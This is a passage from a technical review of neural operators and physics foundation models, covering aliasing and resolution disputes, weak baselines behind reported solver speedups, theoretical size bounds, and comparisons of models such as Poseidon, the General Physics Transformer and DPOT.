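FourCastNet showed that a network with Fourier layers can learn a real, chaotic system well enough to compete with a leading physics-based model. The spherical version showed that using waves suited to the domain keeps long rollouts stable. Neither result shows that neural operators are the best design, and the success of graph networks and Transformers suggests that plentiful data and good training matter at least as much as the choice of architecture.

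Weather forecasting also makes little use of the property that defines a neural operator. The FourCastNet models were trained on a quarter-degree grid, and their main forecast scores come from the same grid. The 2022 team ran its network at 18 kilometres with interpolated data and parameters, but only to measure its speed.

A general physics model has a harder task than a weather model. Every snapshot in ERA5 shows the same planet, with the same mountains and the same air, whereas an engineer may change the shape, the material and the governing equation between problems. Latent Space notes that many areas of physics have only tens or hundreds of thousands of public examples. FourCastNet needed only 54,000 snapshots, but they all described one system. The amount of data also differs, since the five trillion values in Accelerated Understanding's test are about 64,000 times as many as Atlas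 has in one snapshot of the atmosphere.

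## 2023 to 2026: disputes over resolution, accuracy and speed

From 2023, several groups tested neural operators more strictly than the early experiments had. They examined whether a trained network works on any grid, and whether its speed advantage over a numerical solver is as large as its developers report. Mathematicians also studied how large a network must be to learn an operator accurately.

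### How a fast wave passes for a slow one

An evenly spaced grid with r samples per metre can represent up to r/2 full waves per metre. Finer waves show up in the samples as longer waves, an error known as aliasing. The same effect can make car wheels in a film seem to turn backwards.

Suppose an engineer places thermometers every ten centimetres along the rod, so that the limit is five waves per metre. The pattern cos(2πx) makes one full wave over the metre, and cos(18πx) makes nine:

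| Distance along the rod | 0 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave per metre | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Nine waves per metre | 1 | −0.95 | 0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

The patterns agree at every thermometer and are exactly opposite halfway between them, so the readings are not enough to tell which one the rod has. A wave's apparent frequency is the remainder when its true frequency is divided by r, or r minus that remainder if the remainder is more than r/2. Here the remainder is nine, so the apparent frequency is ten minus nine, which is one.

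Nonlinear steps can cause aliasing inside a network even when the input is well sampled. For example, the thermometers can represent a pattern with four waves per metre, but squaring it produces eight waves per metre, which look like two on this grid. Doubling the number of thermometers raises the limit to ten waves per metre, so the finer grid represents all eight correctly. The next Fourier layer therefore applies its weights for frequency 2 on the coarse grid and its weights for frequency 8 on the fine one, so the same network gives different outputs for the same temperature pattern.

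The original Fourier network replaces negative numbers with zero instead of squaring. This puts sharp corners in the curve, and a sharp corner contains waves of every frequency. Some aliasing therefore remains on any finite grid, though it shrinks as the grid gets finer because the highest-frequency waves are the weakest.

### A stricter definition

Discretization convergence promises only that a network's outputs approach a limit as the sampling gets finer. Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators*, considered this too weak, since people run networks on grids of fixed size. The preprint first appeared under the title *Are neural operators really neural operators?*

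Let U be the operator that a network's formulas define, and u the program that actually runs on samples. For an input function f, the difference between them is

aliasing error = U(f) − rebuild( u( sample(f) ) )

where "sample" reads off the values on the grid and "rebuild" draws the output function through the computed values. Bartolucci and colleagues require this error to be zero on every grid fine enough to represent the inputs and outputs exactly. Any two such grids then give the same answer, with no need to go to the limit.

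The wave-by-wave multiplication in a Fourier layer meets this standard, but the nonlinear step generally does not. Errors from one layer can grow as they pass through later ones. The convolutional neural operator, which several members of the group helped develop, meets the standard by moving the data to a finer grid before each nonlinear step and afterward filtering out any waves that the original grid cannot represent.

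To test this, the group trained networks on functions made of at most 30 waves, which 61 samples represent exactly, and then changed the number of samples. The outputs of the Fourier neural operator and an ordinary convolutional network changed with the grid. The convolutional neural operator's outputs stayed the same on all finer grids but changed on coarser ones. The inputs and outputs were random pairs with no physical law connecting them, so the experiment confirms that the inconsistency exists but does not show how much it matters in practice.

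Aliasing can also break symmetries. Shifting a pattern along a ring-shaped rod should shift the prediction with it. Bartolucci and colleagues trained four Fourier networks with different penalties for inconsistency between grids. The most consistent network had an inconsistency of 10% and violated the shift rule by 11%, compared with 99% and 104% for the least consistent.

### New grids and new detail

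A finer grid adds samples and may reveal detail that the coarse grid missed. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested Fourier neural operators on each of these changes separately in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*.

The group first kept the level of detail fixed and changed the grid. They filtered the data for the plate of random patches (Darcy flow) to remove anything finer than eight waves across, trained networks on one grid and ran them on others. On the new grids, the networks produced false detail finer than eight waves across, although neither the training data nor the test data contained detail that fine. The group then kept the grid at 128 by 128 points and changed how much fine detail the data contained. The networks handled unfamiliar detail badly, and the errors grew as the test data became less like the training data.

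The first result is the bigger problem for neural operators, because they should be able to handle new samples of familiar detail. But the group's charts may make the error look worse than it is, because they divide the error at each frequency by the strength of the true field there. Fine waves in the plate's temperature are usually weak, so a large relative error in them can be a small error in degrees.

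The overall errors give a better idea of the size of the problem. The table shows the mean squared error on the unfiltered plate data, in units of 0.0001 and averaged over three training runs.

| Training grid | Run at 16 × 16 | Run at 32 × 32 | Run at 64 × 64 | Run at 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
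| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every network was most accurate on the grid it trained on. From 16 by 16 to 128 by 128, the squared error rose 5.6-fold, so the typical error at a point was about 2.4 times as large. For a network trained at 128 by 128, the typical error was only about 9% higher at 64 by 64, but for one trained at 64 by 64, it was about 54% higher at 128 by 128. On turbulent flow, the false detail also built up during a rollout.

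Sakarvadia and colleagues then tried several remedies. Filtering around the nonlinear steps of a Fourier neural operator did not solve the problem, which suggests that unfamiliar data cause much of the error and aliasing in the layers causes only part of it. The convolutional neural operator reproduced the plate's temperature accurately up to eight waves but predicted almost nothing beyond that, so it left out true detail as well as false detail.

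Sakarvadia and colleagues found that adding the PDE residual to training made the networks less accurate than training on data alone. In the 2021 experiments, the residual removed most of the error on finer grids, but the researchers computed it on a much finer grid than that of the training examples. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe no such second grid, which may explain the difference. They suggest another explanation, that the combined loss is hard to optimize.

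Training on several resolutions at once, with many coarse examples and a few fine ones, did work. For turbulent flow, such a mixture took up 96% less memory than a set of fine examples and cut training from 21.9 hours to 9.6. This is a practical solution, but it is no longer "zero-shot" because the network has seen fine data.

### The case for the defence

The main evidence on the other side comes from Berner and colleagues, whose 2025 preprint was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. To turn an ordinary network into a neural operator, they identify the continuous operation that each layer approximates, then rebuild the layer in terms of positions and distances. For example, a fully connected layer becomes a kernel integral.

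They tested the recipe on a fluid that starts at rest. A network had to predict the fluid's vorticity at a later time from the pattern of forces on the fluid. All the networks in the basic comparison trained on 128 by 128 grids.

- The Fourier neural operator had about the same error on coarser and finer grids as on the training grid. So did OFormer, a Transformer with a cheaper form of attention, although it ran out of memory on the finest grid.
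- The convolutional U-Net and a standard image Transformer did well only at 128 by 128. Stretching U-Net's windows to cover a fixed distance helped, but considerable errors remained.
- Training U-Net on 64, 128 and 256 points a side made it accurate at those three resolutions. It still got worse on finer grids.
- Resizing every input to 128 by 128 and stretching the output back gave consistent answers, but the lost detail limited their accuracy.

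These results show that the design of the layers matters, since the networks had the same task and training data. They also show why mixed training alone does not fully solve the problem for an ordinary network. But a single smooth-looking measure of overall error cannot rule out the kind of fault that Sakarvadia and colleagues found, because weak fine waves add little to the overall error.

The two groups also tested different conditions. A 128 by 128 grid may capture nearly everything in a flow that builds up from rest, but a 16 by 16 grid is too coarse to capture the plate. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that at least some training data must be fine enough to resolve the physics, and that every neural operator has a minimum resolution below which its discretization error is hard to control. They recommend adding a few fine examples to reduce that error, so the two groups largely agree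 on practical advice.

When the training grid already resolves the physics, a neural operator can often give nearly the same answer on another grid, which is useful to an engineer whose measurements come from different instruments. The experiments give little evidence of a much stronger ability, which is to learn from coarse simulations, from data alone, and then predict detail that only fine simulations contain.

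### Why missing detail needs an extra assumption

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that no learning method can always recover detail finer than the spacing of its training data. If the training examples record the output temperature only at whole centimetres, two operators can agree at all of those points and still differ at every half centimetre, so no number of such examples is enough to distinguish them.

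Their theorem uses very simple linear operators. The inputs are known everywhere and have a size between a and 1 at every point. On the training grid, a single example is enough to learn the operator perfectly. But on a grid m times as fine, for at least one operator in the class, every method has an average squared error of at least

(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

If the inputs have size 1 everywhere and the new grid is twice as fine, the error is at least 0.125 even after infinitely many training examples. A discretization convergent network can still fail in this way, because convergence concerns finer sampling of the input and doesn't guarantee accuracy at the output points that super-resolution adds, which training never checked.

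Super-resolution becomes possible if the outputs cannot change too abruptly. Subedi and Tewari assume that for any two points y₁ and y₂, an output w satisfies

|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c |y₁ − y₂|^α

for some constant c and an exponent α between 0 and 1. With α equal to 1 and c equal to five degrees per centimetre, a point halfway between two samples a centimetre apart can differ from the nearer one by at most 2.5 degrees. Solutions of many equations for spreading heat and steady temperatures obey a rule of this kind, and so do the outputs of common neural operators. The rule limits how bad the finer prediction can be, but it does not require the network to know anything about fine detail. Drawing straight lines between the coarse predictions would satisfy it too.

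Physical laws can supply a stronger assumption. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Lanthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many equations keep their form at smaller scales. Ten centimetres of the iron rod behave like a metre of a material whose α is 100 times as large. A program can therefore cut a piece out of a training example, stretch it to full size, adjust the constants and use it as a new example.

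The same idea works without a known solution. The network predicts the field on the whole domain, then predicts one part of it separately, using the first prediction for the values at that part's edges. Training reduces the difference between the two predictions for that part. For steady problems such as the plate, Li and colleagues prove that an operator with no such difference is the true one, provided it is also right for nearly uniform materials. Intuitively, a smoothly varying material looks nearly uniform at a small enough scale.

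After training on flows at a Reynolds number of 1,000, their network could predict flows at values from 250 to 10,000. Across four equations, its error was on average 34% lower than that of standard Fourier neural operators, but the running time doubled. Refining the prediction piece by piece cut the error on Darcy flow by a further 40%. The method is a real advance on fitting data alone, though the average reduction is too small to make a poor prediction good. It also works only when someone knows how the constants in the equation change with scale.

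### Weak baselines

A claim that a network is a thousand times faster than a solver depends heavily on which solver was used. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), both then at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, reviewed such claims for equations related to fluids in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They considered a comparison fair only if the network and the solver were equally accurate or took equally long, and the solver was efficient for the problem.

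The simple rod solver shows why the first rule matters. Making its spacing four times as coarse leaves a quarter of the points and a sixteenth of the time steps, so it runs 64 times faster. Without a check on accuracy, someone could report this as a 64-fold speedup even though the method is the same.

McGreivy and Hakim searched for studies available up to April 2023 and found 82 that compared speed or cost with a standard solver. The results were:

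| Outcome | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Claimed to beat the solver | 76 |
| – of these, used a weak baseline | 60 |
| – of these, possibly used a weak baseline | 2 |
| – of these, used a fair baseline | 14 |
| Reported doing worse than the solver | 4 |
| Reported similar or mixed results | 2 |

The fair comparisons tended to show smaller advantages for the networks. The reviewers also repeated ten of the studies with stronger solvers, and the solver beat the network in seven. On a one-dimensional transport problem, DeepONet had been 24 times faster than the original solver, which took 0.009 seconds. It was ten times slower than the new solver, which reached similar accuracy on a laptop in 0.00006 seconds.

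The 2020 Fourier neural operator's speed advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold when McGreivy and Hakim compared it with a more efficient solver. Their solver matched the network's accuracy with a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, instead of the original solver's 256 by 256. Each cell held eight numbers describing how the flow varies inside it. Even the sevenfold figure compares a network on a graphics processor with a solver on a laptop's ordinary processor.

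This changes the calculation of when a network pays for itself. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting the number of predictions N that satisfies

time to make the data + training time + N × t/s = N × t

where t is the time an equally accurate solver takes and s is the network's speedup. For the fluid-flow network of 2020, N was about 20,000 with the original solver. A sevenfold speedup implies a solver time of about 0.035 seconds, and N rises to about 1.4 million. At that speed, the 30,000 runs in the group's inverse problem would take the solver about 18 minutes instead of 18 hours. These are rough figures, since the required accuracy varies between problems and a faster solver could also shorten the preparation.

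The review left out weather, climate, underground storage of carbon dioxide and inverse problems. The reviewers judged the baselines themselves, and when they wrote to the researchers whose studies they had reviewed, six of the 15 who replied disagreed with them. But the reviewers published their code, changed several verdicts in response to the replies, and gave studies the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. The evidence is strong that published speedups for fluid problems were often far too high.

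### The largest speedups

Anandkumar writes that neural operators have replaced numerical solvers in many areas and are "four to six orders of magnitude faster", or 10,000 to a million times as fast. Her examples are weather, plasma in fusion reactors and carbon dioxide storage.

The speedup claims are best supported for weather. FourCastNet's speedups, in the tens of thousands, were measured against one of the world's leading operational models, a strong baseline, but the comparison did not hold accuracy equal. For the more accurate FourCastNet 3, the reported run times imply a speedup of about 5,800 times in processor time, without adjusting for the different processors or the solver's finer grid. "Replaced" is also too strong a word here, since Anandkumar herself describes weather agencies as running AI models alongside traditional ones.

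Caltech reports that a neural operator can simulate plasma disruptions in a reactor a million times faster than standard simulations. This claim appears to come from the same line of work as a million-fold plasma speedup reviewed by McGreivy and Hakim, who judged the comparison unfair because the network and the solver were not equally accurate. Their judgment does not establish the true speedup. A plasma solver may be much harder to simplify than one for a two-dimensional flow, and even a 10,000-fold speedup would be valuable to someone who has to react during an experiment.

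Anandkumar gives the speedup for carbon dioxide storage without naming a solver, an error level or the hardware, so the figure is hard to judge. In her essay, she also mentions a more modest result from chip manufacturing, where neural operators produced better masks (the stencils for printing circuits) six times faster.

A large speedup is most believable when coarser solvers cannot give a usable answer, which may happen when small eddies or thin layers control the outcome. Networks also have the most difficulty with fine detail in these problems, so comparing them with solvers at equal accuracy matters even more.

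### How large a network has to be

A fast network is still useless if learning the operator takes an impossible number of parameters or examples. Suppose a program describes a temperature curve by the amplitudes of 20 waves and each amplitude can take ten values, which gives 10²⁰ different curves. An operator without any pattern could map each curve to an unrelated result, and a network would have to store every result. Requiring similar curves to give similar results reduces the number of results to store, but a stricter tolerance requires more waves, and the number grows exponentially again.

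Samuel Lanthaler, who also worked on scale-consistent learning, and Andrew Stuart turned this concern into a theorem in 2023. It covers DeepONet, Fourier neural operators and several related designs. If the only thing known about a class of operators is how smooth they are, then some operator in the class needs at least about

exp( c ε^(−γ) )

parameters for an error of ε, where c and γ are positive constants that depend on the class. If c were 1 and γ were ½, an error of 1% would need at least 22,000 parameters, and an error of 0.1% would need 54 trillion. The universal approximation theorems remain true, but they allow networks that nobody could build.

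The bound concerns the worst operator in a very broad class, and physical operators have much more structure. Heat flow multiplies each wave by its own factor, so a single example containing 20 waves is enough to determine all 20 factors. Lanthaler and Stuart also proved that the solution operators of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which appears in mechanics and control theory, avoid the exponential growth. Their proof uses a special network that follows the paths along which the equation carries information. It shows that structure can help, but doesn't guarantee that a general-purpose network will learn that structure.

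The experiments suggest that a neural operator often finds enough of a pattern to be useful. FourCastNet's 54,000 training snapshots would be far too few to learn an operator that had no pattern. But high accuracy is difficult to reach with more data alone. In the plate experiment of March 2020, a hundred times as many examples cut the graph neural operator's error by less than two thirds. If that trend continued, halving the remaining error would take about 26 times as many examples.

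## 2023 to 2026: one model for many kinds of physics

FourCastNet works only for the atmosphere, and a network trained on iron rods is likewise limited to iron rods. From 2023, several groups tried to build a physics foundation model, a single network trained on many physical systems and reusable across them. An engineer with a new problem could then start from the trained network and supply a few dozen simulations instead of thousands.

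Physical systems are hard to combine in one model because they have different variables. A rod has only temperature at each point, while a gas also has pressure, density and velocity. The lifting step of a Fourier neural operator takes a fixed number of values at each point, so a network built for the rod has no weights for pressure.

Differences in units also complicate training. Air pressure is about 100,000 pascals and a fresh wind blows at about 10 metres per second, so a 1% error is 1,000 pascals for pressure and 0.1 metres per second for wind. If the training program squared these errors and added them up, the pressure error would count a hundred million times as much, and the wind error would have almost no effect. Developers therefore rescale each field, but the rescaled data no longer show whether a flow is a millimetre or a kilometre wide.

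The same starting state can also lead to different outcomes, depending on the material and the conditions at the boundaries. A temperature ripple with humps 20 centimetres wide keeps 71% of its height after a minute in an iron rod, but only about 19% in a copper one. A rod with both ends held at zero degrees cools to zero, while one with insulated ends settles at its average temperature. A general model needs information about the material and boundaries, and it also has to handle different shapes and irregular meshes.

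### Attention between physical variables

One neural-operator design deals mainly with the changing list of variables. *Pretraining Codomain Attention Neural Operators for Solving Multiphysics PDEs* (Rahman, George and colleagues, including Anandkumar, 2024) treats each physical variable as a separate token. Each token is one whole field, such as the pressure everywhere, rather than a patch as in an image Transformer. The codomain of a function is the set of values it can take, which here means the list of variables at each point.

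A layer of the codomain attention neural operator works as follows:

1. Before the first layer, the program attaches to each field a learned function of position that is specific to that variable. This is how the network tells a pressure from a velocity. A small network shared by all variables then lifts each field to several values per point.
2. Fourier neural operators, also shared by all variables, turn each field i into three new ones: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
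3. The layer scores every pair of variables by integrating the product of one's query and the other's key over the domain: score(i, j) = ∫ qᵢ(x) · kⱼ(x) dx.
4. For each variable i, the layer turns its scores into positive weights M(i, j) that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. The new field for variable i is the weighted sum Σⱼ M(i, j) vⱼ(x), which passes through one more Fourier neural operator.

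Three variables make nine pairs regardless of the number of sample points, so the layer doesn't have to compare every point with every other. Each score is an integral, so the layer keeps discretization convergence. But each weight is a single number for the whole domain, so the layer can give pressure more weight near a wall than elsewhere only through the surrounding Fourier operators. For irregular meshes, graph neural operator layers transfer the fields to a regular grid and back.

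To add a variable, an engineer trains a new position function for it and a new output module. The existing weights carry over.

In pretraining, the first and general round of training, the program hides part of a snapshot and the network learns to fill it in, so this round doesn't need pairs of earlier and later states. Half of the time the program hides 50% of the points in 60% of the variables, and otherwise it hides 30% of the variables completely. To reconstruct a missing pressure from the velocities, the network has to learn something about how the two are related. In fine-tuning, the second round, the network learns from a few examples to predict the next time step.

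### What carried over to new physics

The main test used water flowing through a channel past a cylinder with a strap attached to its back. The strap is rigid in the simpler system and elastic in the harder one, where it bends and the network must also predict its displacement. Rahman and colleagues pretrained one network on 8,000 snapshots with the rigid strap and another on 8,000 with the elastic strap, at Reynolds numbers of 200 and 2,000. They then fine-tuned both on the elastic strap, using five to 100 examples. The table shows the prediction errors.

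| Network | Pretrained on | Re 400: 5 examples | 25 | 100 | Re 4,000: 5 examples | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Nothing | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.374 | 0.310 | 0.132 |
| Image Transformer | Nothing | 0.211 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.878 | 0.409 | 0.164 |
| Codomain attention | Nothing | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.004 | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Codomain attention | Rigid strap | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.366 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
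| Codomain attention | Elastic strap | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.308 | 0.143 | 0.069 |

Pretraining on the elastic strap gave the lowest error in every column, but that is the same physics with a different viscosity. The rigid strap tests transfer to a new system, and there pretraining made the network worse in four of six columns. Its most impressive result, a drop in error from 0.084 to 0.008 with 25 examples, was probably due to one unlucky run without pretraining. When the group repeated the experiment three times, the average errors were 0.0096 without pretraining and 0.0078 with it.

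Transfer worked much better in a second system, a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. The group pretrained the network on 40,000 snapshots of a flow without temperature, then fine-tuned it to predict velocity and temperature together. With five fine-tuning examples, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.067 for the same network without pretraining, 0.049 for a U-Net and 0.119 for a Fourier neural operator. Under stronger heating, pretraining still cut the error threefold with five examples, but with 25 the errors were closer, at 0.029 with pretraining and 0.040 without. Pretraining seems to help most when the new system is closely related to the original and examples are very scarce.

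The design is also slow. It took 0.44 seconds to make a prediction, six times as long as the image Transformer and more than 30 times as long as the graph network.

### Poseidon

Most of the better-known public physics foundation models are Transformers. Herde, Raonić and colleagues released one of them, *Poseidon*, in 2024. It works at several scales and compares patches within small windows that shift from layer to layer. Its developers include Emmanuel de Bézenac, who helped write the stricter definition of a neural operator a year earlier. As with the weather model Atlas, specialists in operator learning chose attention for their large model.

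Poseidon was trained only on fluid dynamics data. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) lists two sets of simulations of the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations and four of the Euler equations, which describe a compressible gas without viscosity. A demonstration page, *POSEIDON*, lists versions of the model with 21, 158 and 629 million parameters.

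The developers got more training pairs out of each simulation by pairing snapshots any interval apart and giving the network the length of the interval as an input. This works because the same operator carries a field from second 0 to second 2 and from second 3 to second 5, provided the governing law does not change over time. A run with 21 snapshots has 20 pairs of neighbours but 210 pairs in all. These pairs overlap heavily, so they provide less information than 210 independent examples.

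The developers tested Poseidon on 15 further tasks covering a wide variety of equations, and report that it clearly outperformed its rivals in accuracy and the number of examples it needed. This is probably the strongest public evidence that training on fluids helps with other physics. Poseidon is less flexible about resolution. The standard code for the smallest version expects four fields on a 128 by 128 grid, and *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that the model handles other grids by splitting the input into waves and dropping or adding high frequencies until it fits.

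### The General Physics Transformer

Wiesner, Wessling and Baek (2025), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, wanted a model that needs no fine-tuning. Their General Physics Transformer must infer the kind of physics from four successive snapshots of a system. This can work for the same reason that two temperature curves taken a minute apart can show whether the rod is iron or copper, while one curve cannot: the ripples fade at different rates in the two metals. Wiesner and colleagues found that adding a second snapshot gave the largest improvement, and that further snapshots helped less and less.

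The model cuts the snapshots into blocks that span space and time, treats each block as a token and compares all of them through attention. The Transformer does not predict the next state directly. It predicts the rate of change of each field, and an ordinary numerical step then moves the fields forward:

next state = current state + Δt × predicted rate of change

This is the same kind of step the simple rod solver takes, but a network replaces the formula for the bend. The program also calculates how steeply each field changes in space and time and supplies these slopes as extra inputs.

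The training data are 2.4 million snapshots, totaling 1.8 terabytes, from seven kinds of two-dimensional simulations, including shock waves, convection, flow around obstacles and water pushing air out of a porous material. Every input has slots for pressure, density, temperature and two velocities, and the program fills unused slots with zeros. It also rescales each kind of data separately and varies the interval between snapshots, so the network cannot rely on fixed units or a fixed time step.

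### How fair is the 29-fold comparison?

Wiesner and colleagues report that their model's median squared error was 29 times lower than that of a Fourier neural operator of about the same size, roughly 110 million parameters. Both networks trained on the same data and predicted one snapshot from the previous four. Because the errors are squared, the typical error at a point was about five times lower. The mean squared error was only about seven times lower.

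Attention may not be the main reason for the gap. The convolutional U-Net's median squared error was only five times the Transformer's, while the Fourier network's was almost six times the U-Net's. Four of the seven kinds of data contain solid obstacles or pores, and another contains shock waves. A plain Fourier layer is poorly suited to these because it filters out high frequencies, and the Fourier network's predictions were too smooth. A neural operator designed for irregular shapes would have been a stronger baseline.

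The Transformer also took slopes as part of its input and predicted the rate of change instead of the next state, neither of which is part of a standard Fourier network. In the developers' own tests, removing the slopes raised the error almost tenfold in long rollouts, and predicting the next state directly was considerably worse. Both techniques would be easy to add to a neural operator.

Networks of equal size can also need different amounts of computation. A Fourier layer uses each frequency weight once per input, on a single amplitude, whereas a Transformer applies its weights to every token. The medium-sized Transformer needs about 2.7 trillion arithmetic operations for each training example, and a Fourier network with as many parameters would probably need less than a tenth of that. Extra parameters may not make a Fourier network much more accurate. When Rahman and colleagues tested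 one on waves in shallow water, its error was 0.041 with 120 million parameters and 0.046 with 1.9 billion.

The Transformer did better on these problems, and even a version with less than a tenth of the parameters had a lower median error than the Fourier network. But the comparison was between a well-equipped Transformer and a plain Fourier network on flows with walls and shocks, so the result is much narrower than the headline claim.

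A later version of the paper compares the General Physics Transformer with stronger rivals: Poseidon, an earlier Transformer called MPP, and DPOT, which mixes patches with Fourier transforms much as the first FourCastNet did. All had between 112 and 156 million parameters and trained for a million steps on the same data. The General Physics Transformer was the most accurate in long rollouts. Two of the three rivals are also Transformers, so its advantage over them must come from something other than attention.

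### Physics the model had never seen

The developers also tested the model, without any fine-tuning, on systems missing from its training data. These are the mean squared errors from the first version of the paper:

| System | Seen in training? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Flow past obstacles, symmetric edges | Yes | 0.0003 |
| Flow past obstacles, edges that join | Yes | 0.0005 |
| Flow past obstacles, open edges | No | 0.0080 |
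| Shock waves, edges that join | Yes | 0.0089 |
| Shock waves, open edges | No | 0.0091 |
| Supersonic flow past an obstacle | No | 0.14 |
| Turbulent mixing of hot and cold gas | No | 0.21 |

For shock waves, the model handled a new kind of edge almost perfectly. According to the text, it did the same for flow past obstacles, but the table shows an error there 27 times as large as with symmetric edges. The errors were far higher on the two completely new systems, although the predicted supersonic flow correctly had a bow shock in front of the obstacle.

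In the later version, the General Physics Transformer was the only model whose normalized error on new systems stayed below 1 for 24 steps. This is a low standard, because a model with an error of 1 does no better than predicting the average value everywhere. Wiesner and colleagues write that their model is still considerably less precise than numerical solvers and that engineering would need much smaller errors. The model also works only in two dimensions and on a fixed grid of 256 by 128 points.

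### Walrus, the Well and the models of 2026

Three of the General Physics Transformer's datasets came from the Well, a public collection of simulations that Ohana, McCabe and colleagues assembled for machine learning (*The Well*, 2024). It holds 15 terabytes of data on 19 scenarios, from merging neutron stars to sound waves, according to the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*. If each value takes four bytes, the collection contains just under four trillion values, fewer than Accelerated Understanding says its model took in with a single prompt.

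In late 2025, the research collaboration Polymathic AI announced Walrus, a Transformer trained on the Well. Its lead developer, Michael McCabe, hopes broad training will help scientists whose problem is new to their own field but familiar in another. The foundation says Walrus can handle systems as different as exploding stars and moving bacteria. Its article gives no error figures, so the article shows the breadth of the training more than the quality of the predictions.

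Newer models mostly continue in the same direction. *PDE-Transformer* was trained on 16 types of PDE and turns each physical variable into its own tokens, similar to the idea behind codomain attention. *Tadpole* (2026) moves to three dimensions with autoencoders, networks that compress a field and then rebuild it. In November 2026, *Solver-as-Teacher* tested further training on six public models, including versions with 11, 21 and 33 million parameters. The two-dimensional models ran on grids of 160 by 160 points, and the three-dimensional ones on grids of 64 points a side, or about 262,000 points. Public research on general physics models therefore still uses small grids and mostly small networks.

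### Does variety help at equal cost?

A model that covers many kinds of physics could do better on each one than a model trained on that kind alone, because the systems share rules such as the conservation of mass. It could also do worse, because the same parameters have to fit more kinds of behavior. A clean test would train two identical networks with the same amount of computation, one on a single kind of physics and the other on a mixture that includes it, and compare them on that kind. The experiments above did not include this test.

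In the tests of codomain attention, the pretrained network was the same size as the untrained one but had been trained on thousands of extra snapshots. That comparison is fair for an engineer who downloads a finished model and only has to fine-tune it, but not for someone deciding how to allocate a training budget. Wiesner and colleagues trained all the competing models on the full mixture, so their results compare architectures but don't test the value of the mixture.

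DPOT gives some indirect evidence. Its developers pretrained it on 12 datasets and then fine-tuned it on one at a time. Rahman and colleagues compare its published errors with those of networks that trained on a single dataset:

| Network | Parameters | Training data | Shallow water | Reaction and diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 11 million | One dataset | 0.0491 | 0.0268 |
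| Codomain attention | 11 million | One dataset | 0.0407 | 0.0081 |
| DPOT, smallest | 7 million | 12 datasets, then one | 0.0024 | 0.0148 |
| DPOT, largest | 500 million | 12 datasets, then one | 0.0017 | 0.0073 |

On shallow water, even the smallest DPOT had about a seventeenth of the error of the codomain attention network. On reacting and diffusing chemicals, the smallest DPOT did worse than that network, and only the largest did slightly better. But DPOT trained for 1,000 rounds and then another 500, while the other networks trained for 35, so much of its advantage on shallow water may come from longer training.

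Rahman and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of fluid flow, shallow water and diffusion, which they describe as having no variables or equations in common. On this mixture, the Fourier neural operator had an error of 0.0012 and codomain attention had an error of 0.0030, whereas codomain attention had the lower error on single datasets. They suggest that codomain attention needs shared physics to work well. These errors are averages over the mixture, so they don't show whether either network predicted shallow water better or worse than it would have if trained on shallow water alone.

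Ma and colleagues came closest to an equal-budget test by mixing full and simplified physics within a fixed simulation budget. Mixing helped far more with fluid flow than with flame fronts. However, each mixture combined two versions of one equation, not systems as different as neutron stars and bacteria. Accelerated Understanding says that joint training helped its own model, but the public experiments support only the narrower conclusion that earlier training on related physics often helps when examples of the new system are scarce.

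### What theory says about scale

Mathematicians have started to ask how much harder it is to learn a whole family of operators than a single one. Weihs and Schaeffer (2026), in *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning*, study networks that take a description α of the operator along with the input function u. For the rod, α could be the conductivity along its length and u the heating pattern. Their network extends DeepONet's formula with a factor that depends on α:

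output at x ≈ Σₚ Σₖ lₚ(α) bₚₖ(u) tₚₖ(x)

Earlier results had suggested that learning a family might require exponentially more parameters than learning one operator. Weihs and Schaeffer prove that it doesn't. In the worst case, the error for a network with N parameters shrinks roughly like

(log N)^(−1/d)

where d is the larger of two dimensions, that of the domain of α and that of the domain of u. For the rod both are 1. This is the same slow kind of scaling as for a single operator. Halving the error means doubling log N, which takes a network from a million parameters to a trillion. The theorem removes one objection to general physics models, but it does not show that learning several operators together makes any of them more accurate. It also gives nearly the same rate for a simpler network that performed much worse in experiments, so it is little help in choosing a design.

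Real problems are often easier because a few numbers determine the input. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network*, prove that a suitable Transformer's error then shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/s), apart from logarithmic factors, where

s = d_U/γ + d₂/β + (2d₁/α)(1 + 2/γ)

Here d_U is roughly how many numbers determine the input function, and d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the input and output domains. The exponents α, β and γ measure how smooth the inputs, the outputs and the operator are. This α is unrelated to the one above. With n training examples, the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+s)).

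Suppose three numbers, such as the position, width and strength of a flame, determine the rod's starting temperatures, and all three exponents are 1. Then s is 3 + 1 + 6 = 10, and halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many parameters and 4,000 times as many examples. The guarantees cover even the hardest operator that fits the assumptions, and actual networks can do much better, as in the plate experiment of March 2020.

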